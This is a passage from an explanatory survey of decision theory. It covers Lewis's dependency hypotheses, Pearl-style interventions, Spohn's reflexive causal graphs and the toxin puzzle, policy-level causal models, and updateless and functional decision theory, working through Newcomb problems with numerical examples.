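Both readings are intelligible, so the two-boxer needs a reason other than grammar to prefer the forward-looking one. The obvious reason is that it follows what the act causes. Dorst, however, argues that counterfactuals sometimes fail to follow causal relations at all, and rejects Gibbard and Harper's version of causal decision theory on that ground.

Chance creates a separate difficulty, which Gallow illustrates in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Someone offers you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if you win a coin toss, so you will lose either $99 or $100 if you take it. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as declining it.

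### Dependency hypotheses: Savage's states with a causal rule

Lewis's version avoids this problem by moving causation out of the probabilities and into the states. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, accuses Jeffrey's theory of an irrational policy of "managing the news", that is, of seeking good news about matters the agent cannot control. Lewis's states are dependency hypotheses. Each one spells out, as specifically as possible, how everything the agent cares about does and does not depend causally on what she does now. With K₁ to Kₙ for these hypotheses,

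U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × u(A and Kᵢ).

A dependency hypothesis can specify chances when there is no fact about what the outcome would be. Under the hypothesis for the coin, you would have an even chance of losing $99 or $100 if you took the bet, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

The weights in the formula are P(K), not P(K | A). Neal quotes Lewis as insisting that this is essential. With P(K | A), the sum would equal Jeffrey's desirability, because desirability is the same for any set of states.

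Apart from the restriction on what counts as a state, this is Savage's formula. Savage's theory did not say whether "predictor right" was a legitimate state, and Lewis's does. A simpler case shows how the restriction works. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student draws up a table with the states "will pass" and "won't pass" and finds to her delight that not studying dominates. Her mistake is to treat passing as if it did not depend on studying. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to her and studying costs 1. With dependency hypotheses as the states, and some made-up probabilities, her table becomes:

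| | Pass either way (0.3) | Pass only if she studies (0.5) | Fail either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Studying now has an expected utility of 7 and not studying has 3. Not studying no longer dominates, because of the middle column.

Newcomb's problem has a table of the same shape:

| | Full whatever she does | Empty whatever she does | Full only if she takes one box |
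|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The story rules out the third column, in which the contents of the box depend on the act, and without it two-boxing dominates. A modeller who uses "predictor right" as a state brings that column back, because holding the predictor's success constant while the act varies implies that the contents would have been different had the agent chosen differently. If she gives the third column probability r, then by Lewis's formula one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 × r − $1,000, so she should take one box when r exceeds 0.001. A causal decision theorist who two-boxes must therefore be more than 99.9% sure that the act has no influence on the box.

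Skyrms uses almost the same formula, with states that the agent cannot causally influence. Gallow proves that each act has the same expected utility under Lewis's states as under Skyrms's if both sets fix the chances of outcomes given the act, one set is a finer division of the other, and the agent has no unusual evidence about the future. Joyce (1999) reports that Gibbard used Savage's theorem to give causal decision theory an axiomatic foundation, though Joyce does not think the result ideal.

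Lewis's rule determines which states are legitimate but not how probable they are, so the agent's expectations about her own act can still affect those probabilities. Let a be her credence that she will take one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, her probability that the box is full is 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a). As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected value of one-boxing rises from $500,000 to $892,000, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. For the man in Damascus, however, the better act depends on what he expects to do. If he is 90% confident that he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. If he is 90% confident that he will flee, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99.

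### Cutting the arrow into the act

Causal graphs can be used to calculate what an act would cause without first interpreting a counterfactual. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. The arrows never form a loop. Once the values of a variable's parents are known, only its effects can provide further information about it. In an example from *Causal decision theories*, wetness is the only thing that makes a sidewalk slippery, so someone who knows the sidewalk is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness from the season.

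This condition lets one write the probability of a complete course of events as a product with one factor for each variable, its probability given its parents. For Newcomb's problem, take four variables: the agent's disposition, the forecast, the act and the payoff. The disposition has arrows to the forecast and to the act, and each of these has an arrow to the payoff. The product is then

P(disposition) × P(forecast | disposition) × P(act | disposition) × P(payoff | forecast, act).

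Suppose that half of all people are disposed to take one box and half to take both, that everyone acts on their disposition, and that the forecast matches the disposition 99% of the time. An observer who sees someone take one box can infer her disposition, and from that he can conclude that the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. He reasons backwards along the arrow from disposition to act, then forwards along the arrow from disposition to forecast.

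The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes this observer from an agent who has the power to set the act herself. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, describes Pearl's procedure, which for Newcomb's problem goes as follows:

1. Erase the arrow from the disposition to the act, because the agent's intervention now takes the place of the act's usual causes.
2. Strike the factor P(act | disposition) from the product and keep the other factors as they were.
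3. Set the act to "one box", written do(one box), and add up the remaining products in which the box is full: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.
4. Set the act to "both" and do the same. The sum is again 0.5, because nothing in it mentions the act.

The expected payoffs are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If 90% of people were one-boxers, they would be $892,000 and $893,000. If the predictor's accuracy were also lowered to 60%, they would be $580,000 and $581,000. The model includes the predictor's accuracy, but changing it raises or lowers both expected payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The order of events doesn't affect her choice either. Spohn points out that two-boxing requires only that the act have no causal influence on the forecast, and that putting the forecast first just makes this easier to see.

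Causal decision theory treats the smoking gene case the same way. Once the arrow from gene to smoking is removed, Jeffrey's numbers give a cancer risk of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067 whether the smoker continues or quits. Continuing is then better by 5 − 4 × 0.067, or about 4.7 units, whereas under EDT it was 1.8 units worse.

Fusco notes that Pearl's do-operation is one way to make precise the kind of supposition that CDT requires. It also rules out back-tracking by stipulation, since an intervention never changes anything upstream of the act. But the modeller still has to decide where the agent intervenes. The procedure above sets the act and cuts it off from the mind that produces it, which treats the choice as beginning when the agent's hand moves towards the boxes.

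### Spohn's extra node and the toxin puzzle

When taunted that one-boxers end up rich, two-boxers traditionally reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Wolfgang Spohn, who had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, came to find this reply self-pitying. He proposes keeping CDT but changing the causal graph. Besides nodes for acts and ordinary events, his graphs have a node for the agent's whole decision situation, which consists of her beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. He calls such a model "reflexive" because the agent uses it to think about the causes of her own act.

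His clearer case is the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the reward depends only on the scan. You would gladly be sick for $10,000, but by noon the scan will be over and drinking will gain you nothing. If you can foresee this, it seems you cannot intend to drink.

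Spohn draws two graphs of the story. In one, you decide at noon, and the decision has an arrow to the act but none to the scan. Not drinking is then better whatever the scan showed. In the other, you decide before midnight, and the decision has arrows to both the scan and the act. If an afternoon of sickness is as bad for you as losing $500, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to is worth nothing. Only the second graph fits what the scientist asked for, so Spohn concludes that you should decide to drink, and then drink at noon without reconsidering.

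Spohn means "decide" in a strong sense. A person who has decided intends to stick to the decision and does not even entertain the idea of reconsidering it. Each act in his models therefore has exactly one decision behind it, and someone who foresees deciding again at noon has not yet decided. Spohn finds this demanding but not excessive, since people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning. But most such plans are still worth carrying out in the morning, unlike a plan to drink the toxin. Whether a person with nothing left to gain can keep from reconsidering is a question about human psychology that we cannot settle by drawing a graph.

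### One box from an early decision

Newcomb's problem has the same two graphs. If the agent decides in front of the boxes, her decision causes only her act, and she should take both. If she decided before the predictor examined her, her decision can be a common cause of her act and the forecast. If the forecast matches her decision 99% of the time, deciding to take one box has an expected value of $990,000, and deciding to take both has an expected value of $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here they are calculated using only ordinary causal arrows that run forward in time.

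Ellery Eells had already added a node for the decision situation in 1982, and reached the opposite verdict. He reasoned that the act and the forecast must have a common cause, because they are correlated and neither causes the other. In his graph, this unknown cause has arrows to the forecast and to the decision situation, which causes the act. As in his tickle defence, the agent's knowledge of her own decision situation screens off the correlation between her act and the forecast, so two-boxing is better. Intervening on the decision instead of the act would not help her, because the decision has no arrow to the forecast in Eells's graph.

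| | What the forecast depends on | What the decision affects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late decision | Something other than the decision | The act | Both boxes |
| Eells's graph | An unknown earlier cause, which also influences the decision | The act | Both boxes |
| Early decision | The decision itself | The act and the forecast | One box |

Spohn uses smoking to show that CDT itself requires this distinction. In the case of the smoking gene, abstaining is useless. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, independently of smoking, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. For the same reason, Spohn denies that he has adopted EDT. He counts a correlation between act and forecast only when the agent's own decision produces it. In a 2003 paper, Spohn extends the argument to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

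### The shadow arrow

Most models of Newcomb's problem have no node for the decision, so Spohn has to explain how his graph changes when that node is removed. His general rule for deleting a variable preserves the dependencies that ran through it. If the variable was a link in a chain, an arrow joins its two neighbours directly. If it was a common cause of two other variables, an arrow runs from the earlier one to the later one. An arrow in a smaller graph may therefore represent a common cause that the graph leaves out.

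In the early-decision graph, this rule puts an arrow from the forecast to the act because the forecast came first. The agent's intervention then erases every arrow into the act, including this one. This leaves no link between the act and the forecast, so taking both boxes is again the best choice in the model.

Spohn therefore changes the rule for the agent's current decision. Arrows between the act and the decision's other effects must start from the act, even if they run backwards in time. This gives an arrow from the act to the forecast, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow". The arrow means that a decision missing from the graph caused both the act and the forecast, not that the act influences the past. Because the intervention does not remove this arrow, the probability of a full box is 0.99 if the agent one-boxes and 0.01 if the agent two-boxes.

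Spohn defends the change, which looks ad hoc, with a variant of the case in which the scientist reads the traces of your midnight intention the following evening instead of at midnight. The scan now comes after the drinking, so even under the unmodified rule there is an arrow from act to scan, and it survives. In both versions the decision causes the act and the scan, and the time of the scan should not affect what it is rational to do. Under the unmodified rule the advice depends on that time, which is a good reason to reject the rule.

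A second adjustment matters more, because Eells's reasoning applies to Spohn's graph too. If the agent already knows that she has decided on one box, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and taking the extra $1,000 seems to have no downside. Spohn requires the agent in a reflexive model to be certain of her own decision situation, but he removes this certainty, and everything that follows from it, from the smaller model that she uses to choose. His reason is that an agent's belief about what she will do results from her intention and plays no part in forming it. This is plausible while she is still deciding, but once she has decided, only her refusal to reconsider keeps her from using what she knows.

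Spohn has no general rule for models with several decisions. "I don't know, and I think nobody knows," he writes about the right rule. This does not affect the toxin puzzle or Newcomb's problem, which each involve one decision and one act.

### Whether she had decided all along

In the toxin puzzle the scientist makes the offer before the scan, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may first hear of the boxes when she is standing in front of them, hours after the predictor has finished. Spohn's graph fits her case only if she had already decided, and he says that she had. On his account, her rationality committed her to taking one box all along, her deliberation only uncovers that commitment, and the predictor could observe her steady rationality beforehand. He compares the commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered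 it. He admits that this may be a weak point in his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only one.

The comparison is not very close, because almost anyone asked about polar bears in Africa gives the same answer at once, whereas people argue with themselves about Newcomb's problem and change their minds. A predictor who examined Spohn in the 1980s, for example, would have found a convinced two-boxer, and it is hard to believe that he was already committed to one box then.

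Neal objects that Spohn's view contradicts the common-sense idea that a person can reconsider an opinion and reach a quite different one. In Neal's version of the problem, the agent has ample time to deliberate, with pencil and paper, after the boxes have been filled, and she is free to reverse any view she held before. He argues that this time is essential because deliberation before the forecast could influence it, and EDT and CDT might then no longer disagree.

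Spohn can reply that the freedom to reconsider does not make the result unpredictable. Neal says he means "free" in the ordinary sense, which does not require indeterminism. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who deliberate at length, then something about them before the forecast must have largely settled how their deliberation would end, and Spohn would call that a decision they had not yet noticed.

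This reply establishes that there was an earlier cause, but Eells's graph also includes one. We cannot tell from the predictor's accuracy whether this cause was already the agent's decision or only something that would later influence it, such as her temperament or education. The second description seems more accurate for the predictors that Neal thinks could exist today, because they forecast from statistical patterns among people, using facts such as age and school grades, and do not read the agent's decision itself.

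Appealing to rationality does not settle the matter either, because the argument is circular. Spohn's agent was committed to one box because one-boxing is rational, and one-boxing is rational because her commitment influenced the forecast. A consistent two-boxer could just as well say that she had been committed to two boxes all along.

Spohn could reply that Neal's agent has not yet decided, in his strict sense of "decide", because she is prepared to reconsider. But then his argument does not apply to her, and by his own late-decision graph she should take both boxes. His argument does apply to people who hear of the problem before the predictor examines them. Orthodox causal decision theorists can give such people similar advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, although the act of one-boxing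 remains irrational. Spohn, by contrast, sees nothing irrational in carrying out the decision to one-box if that decision was rational and included a refusal to reconsider.

If the agent first hears of the boxes after the prediction has been made, it is more natural to say that the predictor read her way of deciding than that it read her decision about the boxes. Some causal-graph models therefore give the decision rule its own node.

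## The decision rule as a variable in a causal graph

In Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent must have decided about the boxes before the predictor examined her. A decision rule, which is a policy for a single decision, is easier to place that early because she can have one before she hears of the boxes.

### A parent for every probability rule

The technique for drawing a decision rule as a variable comes from causal models of games. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) starts from an ordinary causal graph and gives each variable one extra parent, called its "mechanism". The mechanism's value is the rule that sets the variable's probabilities given its other parents. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. The statistician Philip Dawid had already drawn diagrams with these extra parents, but he did not study how the mechanisms depend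 on one another.

In games, decision rules do depend on one another. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system decides whether to offer her a job. The system observes her education but not whether she is hard-working. Her best choice depends on how the system treats graduates, so the graph has an arrow from the system's decision rule to hers.

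Because of these arrows, the timing of an intervention matters. If someone forces the worker to attend university after both rules are fixed, the firm goes on hiring as before. If someone instead fixes her rule as "always attend" before the firm settles its own, the firm can take into account that her degree now reveals nothing about her temperament. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the method to interventions that only some agents can see, and use it to model commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by fixing her policy before the game begins.

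A predictor is in much the same position as the firm. It can respond to the agent's rule but not to a last-minute change in her act. MacDermott and colleagues therefore draw an arrow from her decision rule to the mechanism of the forecast. This is their addition, since Hammond and colleagues allowed extra arrows only into decision rules. Their graph of Newcomb's problem has these arrows:

- decision rule → act → payoff
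- decision rule → forecast's mechanism → forecast → payoff

The forecast has no other parents, so its mechanism is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. With a 99% predictor, that probability is 0.99 if the agent's rule is to take one box and 0.01 if her rule is to take both. The graph no longer needs a separate node for her disposition.

### Three ways to evaluate an option

The agent can now vary her act or her rule, and she can do so by conditioning or by intervening. MacDermott and colleagues compare three calculations:

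- **Condition on the act.** Her act is evidence about her rule, and her rule is evidence about the forecast. This is EDT, with its usual values of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.
- **Intervene on the act.** This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act tells her nothing about the rule or the forecast. This is CDT, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.
- **Intervene on the rule.** The act and the forecast both depend on the rule, so both change with it. The values are the same as for EDT.

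With U for the payoff, the three quantities are

E[U | act, observation], E[U | do(act), observation] and E[U | do(rule)].

MacDermott and colleagues propose the last as a definition of functional decision theory (FDT), provided the arrows in the graph can represent logical dependence as well as physical causation. Yudkowsky and Soares, who introduced FDT, say it treats the agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function.

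The formula for FDT also leaves out the agent's observation. This matters when the boxes are transparent, but not in Newcomb's original problem, where the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing.

### When the agent can see the money

The graph of Transparent Newcomb has an extra arrow from the forecast to the act, because the agent sees the result of the forecast before she chooses. The predictor forecasts only what she would do if she saw that the second box was full, which is one part of her rule. MacDermott and colleagues recommend always modeling forecasts as dependent on the rule, because a forecast that depended on the act would create a loop in this graph.

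There are four rules that involve no randomising. With a 99% predictor, they earn:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |

Followers of EDT and CDT take both boxes whatever they see, and earn an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues also give $11,000, but their written sum omits the extra $1,000 earned in the rare case where the box is full, and would come to $10,990.

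The best rule earns $990,010. Before the forecast, a follower of either theory would pay up to $979,010 for a way to bind herself to that rule. An agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act earns the same $990,010 without any means of commitment.

To act this way, she must compare rules instead of acts, and she must do so without conditioning on seeing the million. If she does condition on it, a rule that takes one box when it is full gets her $1,000,000 and a rule that takes both gets her $1,001,000, so taking both wins. Her probability of seeing a full box is 0.99 under the first rule and 0.01 under the second, but this difference drops out of the comparison once she treats the full box as given. With a perfect predictor, the calculation for the two-boxing rule is undefined, because the box is never full under that rule.

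To get the $990,010, the agent has to vary the rule and also stop conditioning on what she saw. If she ignores the observation but still intervenes on her act, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as in the original problem.

### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. A theory is evidential if it conditions on the choice, causal if it intervenes on the choice in a graph of physical causes, and functional if it intervenes in a graph that includes logical dependence. It is "updateful" if it selects an act and conditions on the observation, and "updateless" if it selects a rule without conditioning on the observation. In this scheme, the usual EDT and CDT are updateful and the usual FDT is updateless.

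| Theory | What it maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| act, observation] | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U \| do(act), observation], physical graph | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(act), observation], logical graph | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| rule] | one box | one box | cooperate |
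| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(rule)], physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E[U \| do(rule)], logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

"Updateless" here covers two changes, selecting a rule instead of an act and not conditioning on observations. The two are separate. In Newcomb's original problem the agent observes nothing, yet CDT takes both boxes and updateless CDT takes one, so the whole difference comes from intervening on the rule instead of the act. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem where selecting a rule would differ from selecting an act if the agent conditions on its observations in both cases. That seems right for evidential theories, but Newcomb's problem is a counterexample for causal ones. A causal theory that selected the rule and still conditioned on observations would take one box in Newcomb's problem, take both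 in the transparent version and defect against the twin. No theory in the table gives that combination.

Updateful FDT appears to be new. MacDermott and colleagues suggest graphing it by reversing the arrow between rule and act, so that choosing the act logically affects the rule. Updateful FDT agrees with EDT on all three problems but not on XOR blackmail. In the version in the blog post *Operationalizing FDT*, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. EDT recommends burning the money because doing so is evidence that she will live. Updateful FDT doesn't recommend it, because burning the money does nothing to keep her alive, either physically or logically.

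Updateless EDT agrees with FDT on all three problems. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two theories seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. They would disagree about Jeffrey's smoker if the gene influenced her decision rule. The rule "continue smoking" would then be evidence that she has the bad form of the gene, so updateless EDT would advise her to quit, as EDT does. FDT would treat her as intervening on the rule, which makes her risk of cancer the same either way, so it would advise her to continue.

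Updateless EDT may get the smoking lesion problem wrong even when the problem is well defined. Some complain that the original version is not, and *Smoking Lesion Steelman* presents a repaired version as one that CDT solves correctly and updateless EDT does not. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett prefers a causal theory of policies to an evidential one for much the same reason. Barnett's "policy-based causal decision theory" is a form of updateless CDT.

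### What it means to set the rule

The forecast can depend on the decision rule only if the rule exists before the forecast is made. An agent already standing in front of the boxes is therefore evaluating a change to something in her past. Barnett accepts this and says that choosing to one-box also means "choosing to have been" the kind of agent that one-boxes.

Barnett defends the idea by pointing out that people usually choose between one box and two on principles that also apply to other problems. For Barnett, a policy is a list of decision problems with an act for each, so anyone who is free to choose the act is also free to choose among policies that contain it. Joyce holds that a follower of CDT can wish she had a one-boxer's options but does not have them. Barnett's argument does not really answer this. It shows that the agent's act and policy must agree, which a two-boxer can accept,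 but it does not show that the agent can still affect the policy the predictor examined.

The modeller must also decide how much of the agent's behaviour the rule covers. In Barnett's example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets a $100 discount if she registered in advance last year, but she cannot remember whether she did. If p is her probability that she registered, signing up has an expected value of 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so she should sign up only if p is at least 0.5. The best overall plan was to register and then sign up, for a gain of $50. If her policy covered both steps, the theory would imply that she should sign up even if she had almost certainly not registered. Barnett avoids this by treating policies as different only if they differ about the present act.

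### Twins and two kinds of causation

The table's last column depends on what an intervention on the rule changes. MacDermott and colleagues describe the twins as two agents whose identical source code compiles into the same policy. They draw two graphs.

In the physical graph, the source code is a common cause of the agent's rule and the twin's rule. Intervening on the agent's rule changes what the code compiles to only on her side, so the twin's choice stays the same. Updateless CDT therefore defects for the same reason CDT does.

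In the logical graph, an intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so an arrow goes from the agent's rule to the twin's. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000. Neither twin observes anything before choosing, so being updateless cannot remove the disagreement.

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the causal graph has a physical arrow from the agent's rule to the forecast. If the predictor had read the source code instead of the compiled program, the code would be a common cause of the rule and the forecast. Intervening on the rule would then leave the forecast unchanged, so updateless CDT would take both boxes. Its choice therefore depends on what the predictor read, which the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify.

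Barnett tries to settle such cases without logical causation, by specifying which physical thing the policy node stands for. It is the earliest physical object that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. Two stories about a professor and two infallible students show how this works:

- The professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and each student builds an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy node. Both agents' acts depend on it, so each agent should cooperate.
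- The professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to produce the same algorithm independently. Each agent's policy node is now its own designer's work. Neither design causes the other, so each agent should defect.

The agents could be identical in the two stories and still receive different advice. An advocate of FDT would say both pairs should cooperate, because the agents compute the same thing whatever their history.

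Barnett requires the object to implement the procedure because otherwise, in a deterministic universe, the earliest thing that settles the agent's policy would be the initial state of the universe. The boundary is less clear for people. If a smoker's lesion counted as part of her policy, setting the policy would also set the lesion, and the theory would advise her not to smoke. Barnett thinks the lesion should be a separate influence on the policy, but admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

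### How to measure what each theory needs

The theories also need different information, which MacDermott and colleagues describe in terms of the experiments that could supply it.

| Theory | What the agent needs to know | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | How payoffs vary with acts, given what agents observed | Record what similar agents see, do and earn |
| Updateless EDT | How payoffs vary with rules | Record similar agents' rules and earnings |
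| CDT | How payoffs change when someone sets the act | Assign acts at random |
| Updateless CDT | How payoffs change when someone sets the rule | Assign rules at random |
| Both forms of FDT | How payoffs change under a logical intervention | No known method |

Random assignment works because it replaces the usual reasons for an act. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* gives the example of a trial that pays its treatment group to do something health-conscious people tend to do. If someone in this group does it, that is no evidence that they care more about their health than people in the control group do.

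To measure the effect of acts in Newcomb's problem, the experimenter has to assign them in a way that the predictor cannot foresee. The opaque box will then be full equally often for people told to take one box and people told to take both. To measure the effect of rules, the experimenter must assign them before the predictor examines anyone. Rules are harder to record than acts, because a rule includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The experimenter can run a program on inputs that represent those situations, but may have to rely on what a person says she would do.

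Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, analyses a similar intervention. The variable behind the act in Sjölander's graph is the decision theory that a person follows, and an arrow from it to the forecast allows for predictors who can detect it. A policy-maker wants to know which theory to promote across a population, for instance through education. Let c be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and e the probability if everyone follows EDT. If everyone's beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, the average payoffs are

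- CDT: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − c)
- EDT: $1,000,000 × (1 − e)

EDT does better when c − e is greater than 0.001. Jeffrey's formula applies the same threshold to the observed difference in how often one-boxers and two-boxers find the box full. These two differences can be far apart. Suppose half the population has schooling that leads 80% of them to take one box, and 80% of the other half take both. A predictor who looks only at schooling is right 80% of the time. One-boxers find the box full 80% of the time and two-boxers 20%, so EDT recommends taking one box. But if the policy-maker converts everyone to EDT, their schooling stays the same, so only half of them find a full box. They average $500,000, compared with $501,000 under CDT.

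Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if agents' beliefs are correct and the choice of theory affects payoffs only through the act. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the theory may also affect payoffs through the forecast. A theory that randomises can do better than both, as Neal's 0.8 policy does against a predictor that always forecasts the more likely act.

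No comparable experiment exists for FDT. A researcher can change the code on one machine or on every machine, but these are physical interventions, whereas FDT requires the agent to know what would follow if the same code had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that "we cannot yet say" how an agent could find this out, even in principle.

*Operationalizing FDT* suggests a procedure for drawing the logical graph. The modeller starts with an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, and revises it until it matches the conditional independences in her probabilities. But once she knows the facts, she gives them probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves little dependence to test. The post suggests going back to an earlier state in which she did not know them, or measuring how much the arguments for two facts have in common. It acknowledges that a proper formalisation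 would not need the initial guess.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids logical interventions by having the agent hold joint beliefs about her own policy and her environment. Conditioning on her act then gives her evidence about other agents that function as she does. The paper describes this as a form of EDT that captures some of FDT's core intuitions. It can handle the twin case, but conditioning alone does not distinguish the evidence her act gives about a similar twin from the evidence it gives about a gene that influences her.

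## The policy as the output of a computation: updateless and functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others wanted a theory that distinguishes a twin who reasons like the agent from a gene that influences her. On their view, an agent who deliberates is computing a function, and her choice settles the output for anything else that computes the same function, which includes the twin but not the gene.

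### One output in two places

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. For example, if a calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, a calculator on the other side of the world will show 7336 for the same sum, although neither affects the other. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's display and would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidental similarity does not count, because if two calculators both happen to be pink, buying a green one here would have left the other one pink.

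In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision procedure takes the place of the sum. The predictor bases the forecast on a model of that procedure, so if the model is accurate, the act and the forecast are the same output in two places. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, she must also imagine a forecast of "both". A 99% predictor is like a slightly unreliable calculator, so the link is weaker but still exists. The agent therefore takes one box.

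A lesion that causes cancer contains no model of the smoker, so FDT tells her to smoke. To formalize the problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion changes her utilities, and therefore which of two decision functions she runs, and that she cannot tell which one she is running. If smoking is worth $1,000 to someone with the lesion and p is her probability of having it, smoking is better by p × $1,000. They still find the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. Neal, a two-boxer, would keep the problem, and he thinks FDT should recommend smoking even if the lesion acts on the smoker's decision rule. He asks anyone who rejects CDT in Newcomb's problem to say where their disagreement with CDT begins on the path from the lesion to the predictor.

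### What the agent chooses in each theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory came first, and people were debating it online in 2009, before he had published it. In this theory, the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the computation that produces her act, along with the output of every other instance of that computation. Before choosing, she conditions on what she has observed. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) credit Yudkowsky and, independently, Spohn with the idea of varying the algorithm's output rather than the physical act.

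Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as a program S that takes an input X, containing all the agent's memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, and it calls S. The agent may be unsure which program the world is, so it assigns probabilities to a list of candidates. For each possible Y, it works out how the candidates would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. No agent can trace every consequence of a mathematical fact, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that estimates them, but does not specify how it would work.

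Dai's agent never updates the probabilities of the candidate worlds, which is why the theory later got the name "updateless". The 2009 post does not use that name, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes. The input X only tells the agent that it must decide what S should return on X. The agent can usually ignore a world in which nothing calls S with that input, because its answer makes no difference there. But if a predictor in that world works out what S would return on X, the answer does matter, and the world counts at its full original probability.

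Choosing one output for one input can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate with herself. Suppose two copies of her receive the numbers 1 and 2, each presses a red or a green button, and they win $10 if they press different ones. The best output for "1" depends on the output for "2", and the reverse, so two copies who reason alike may both press red. Dai's revision of 2010 avoids this by choosing a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which is a policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the value of a mapping f as

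EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E runs over the ways the candidate worlds might unfold, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. She finds the best mapping before she looks at her input, and then applies it. "Red on 1, green on 2" wins the $10.

The 2017 paper on FDT has a formula closer to Dai's first version. The agent picks the act a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)],

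where V is her payoff, P her probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and x her observation. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her own model that stands for the output of her procedure on exactly these inputs. A different observation would lead her to intervene on a different variable, but she never conditions on x. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses among policies, though the difference does not matter for the problems in their paper. The graph definition by MacDermott and colleagues follows the policy version.

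| Theory | What the agent chooses | Does she condition on her observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless (Yudkowsky) | An act, as the output of her computation | Yes |
| Updateless, 2009 (Dai) | An output for one input | No |
| Updateless, 2010 (Dai) | A mapping from every input to an output | No |
| Functional, 2017 formula | An output for one observation | No |
| Functional, preferred version | A whole policy | No |

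In Transparent Newcomb, choosing a single output is enough. The agent sees a full box and varies only her output for "full". Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Then

- output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- output "both": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing is better whatever q is. While looking at the million, she evaluates taking both boxes by imagining that, if she took both, she would probably be looking at an empty box.

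### Counterfactual mugging

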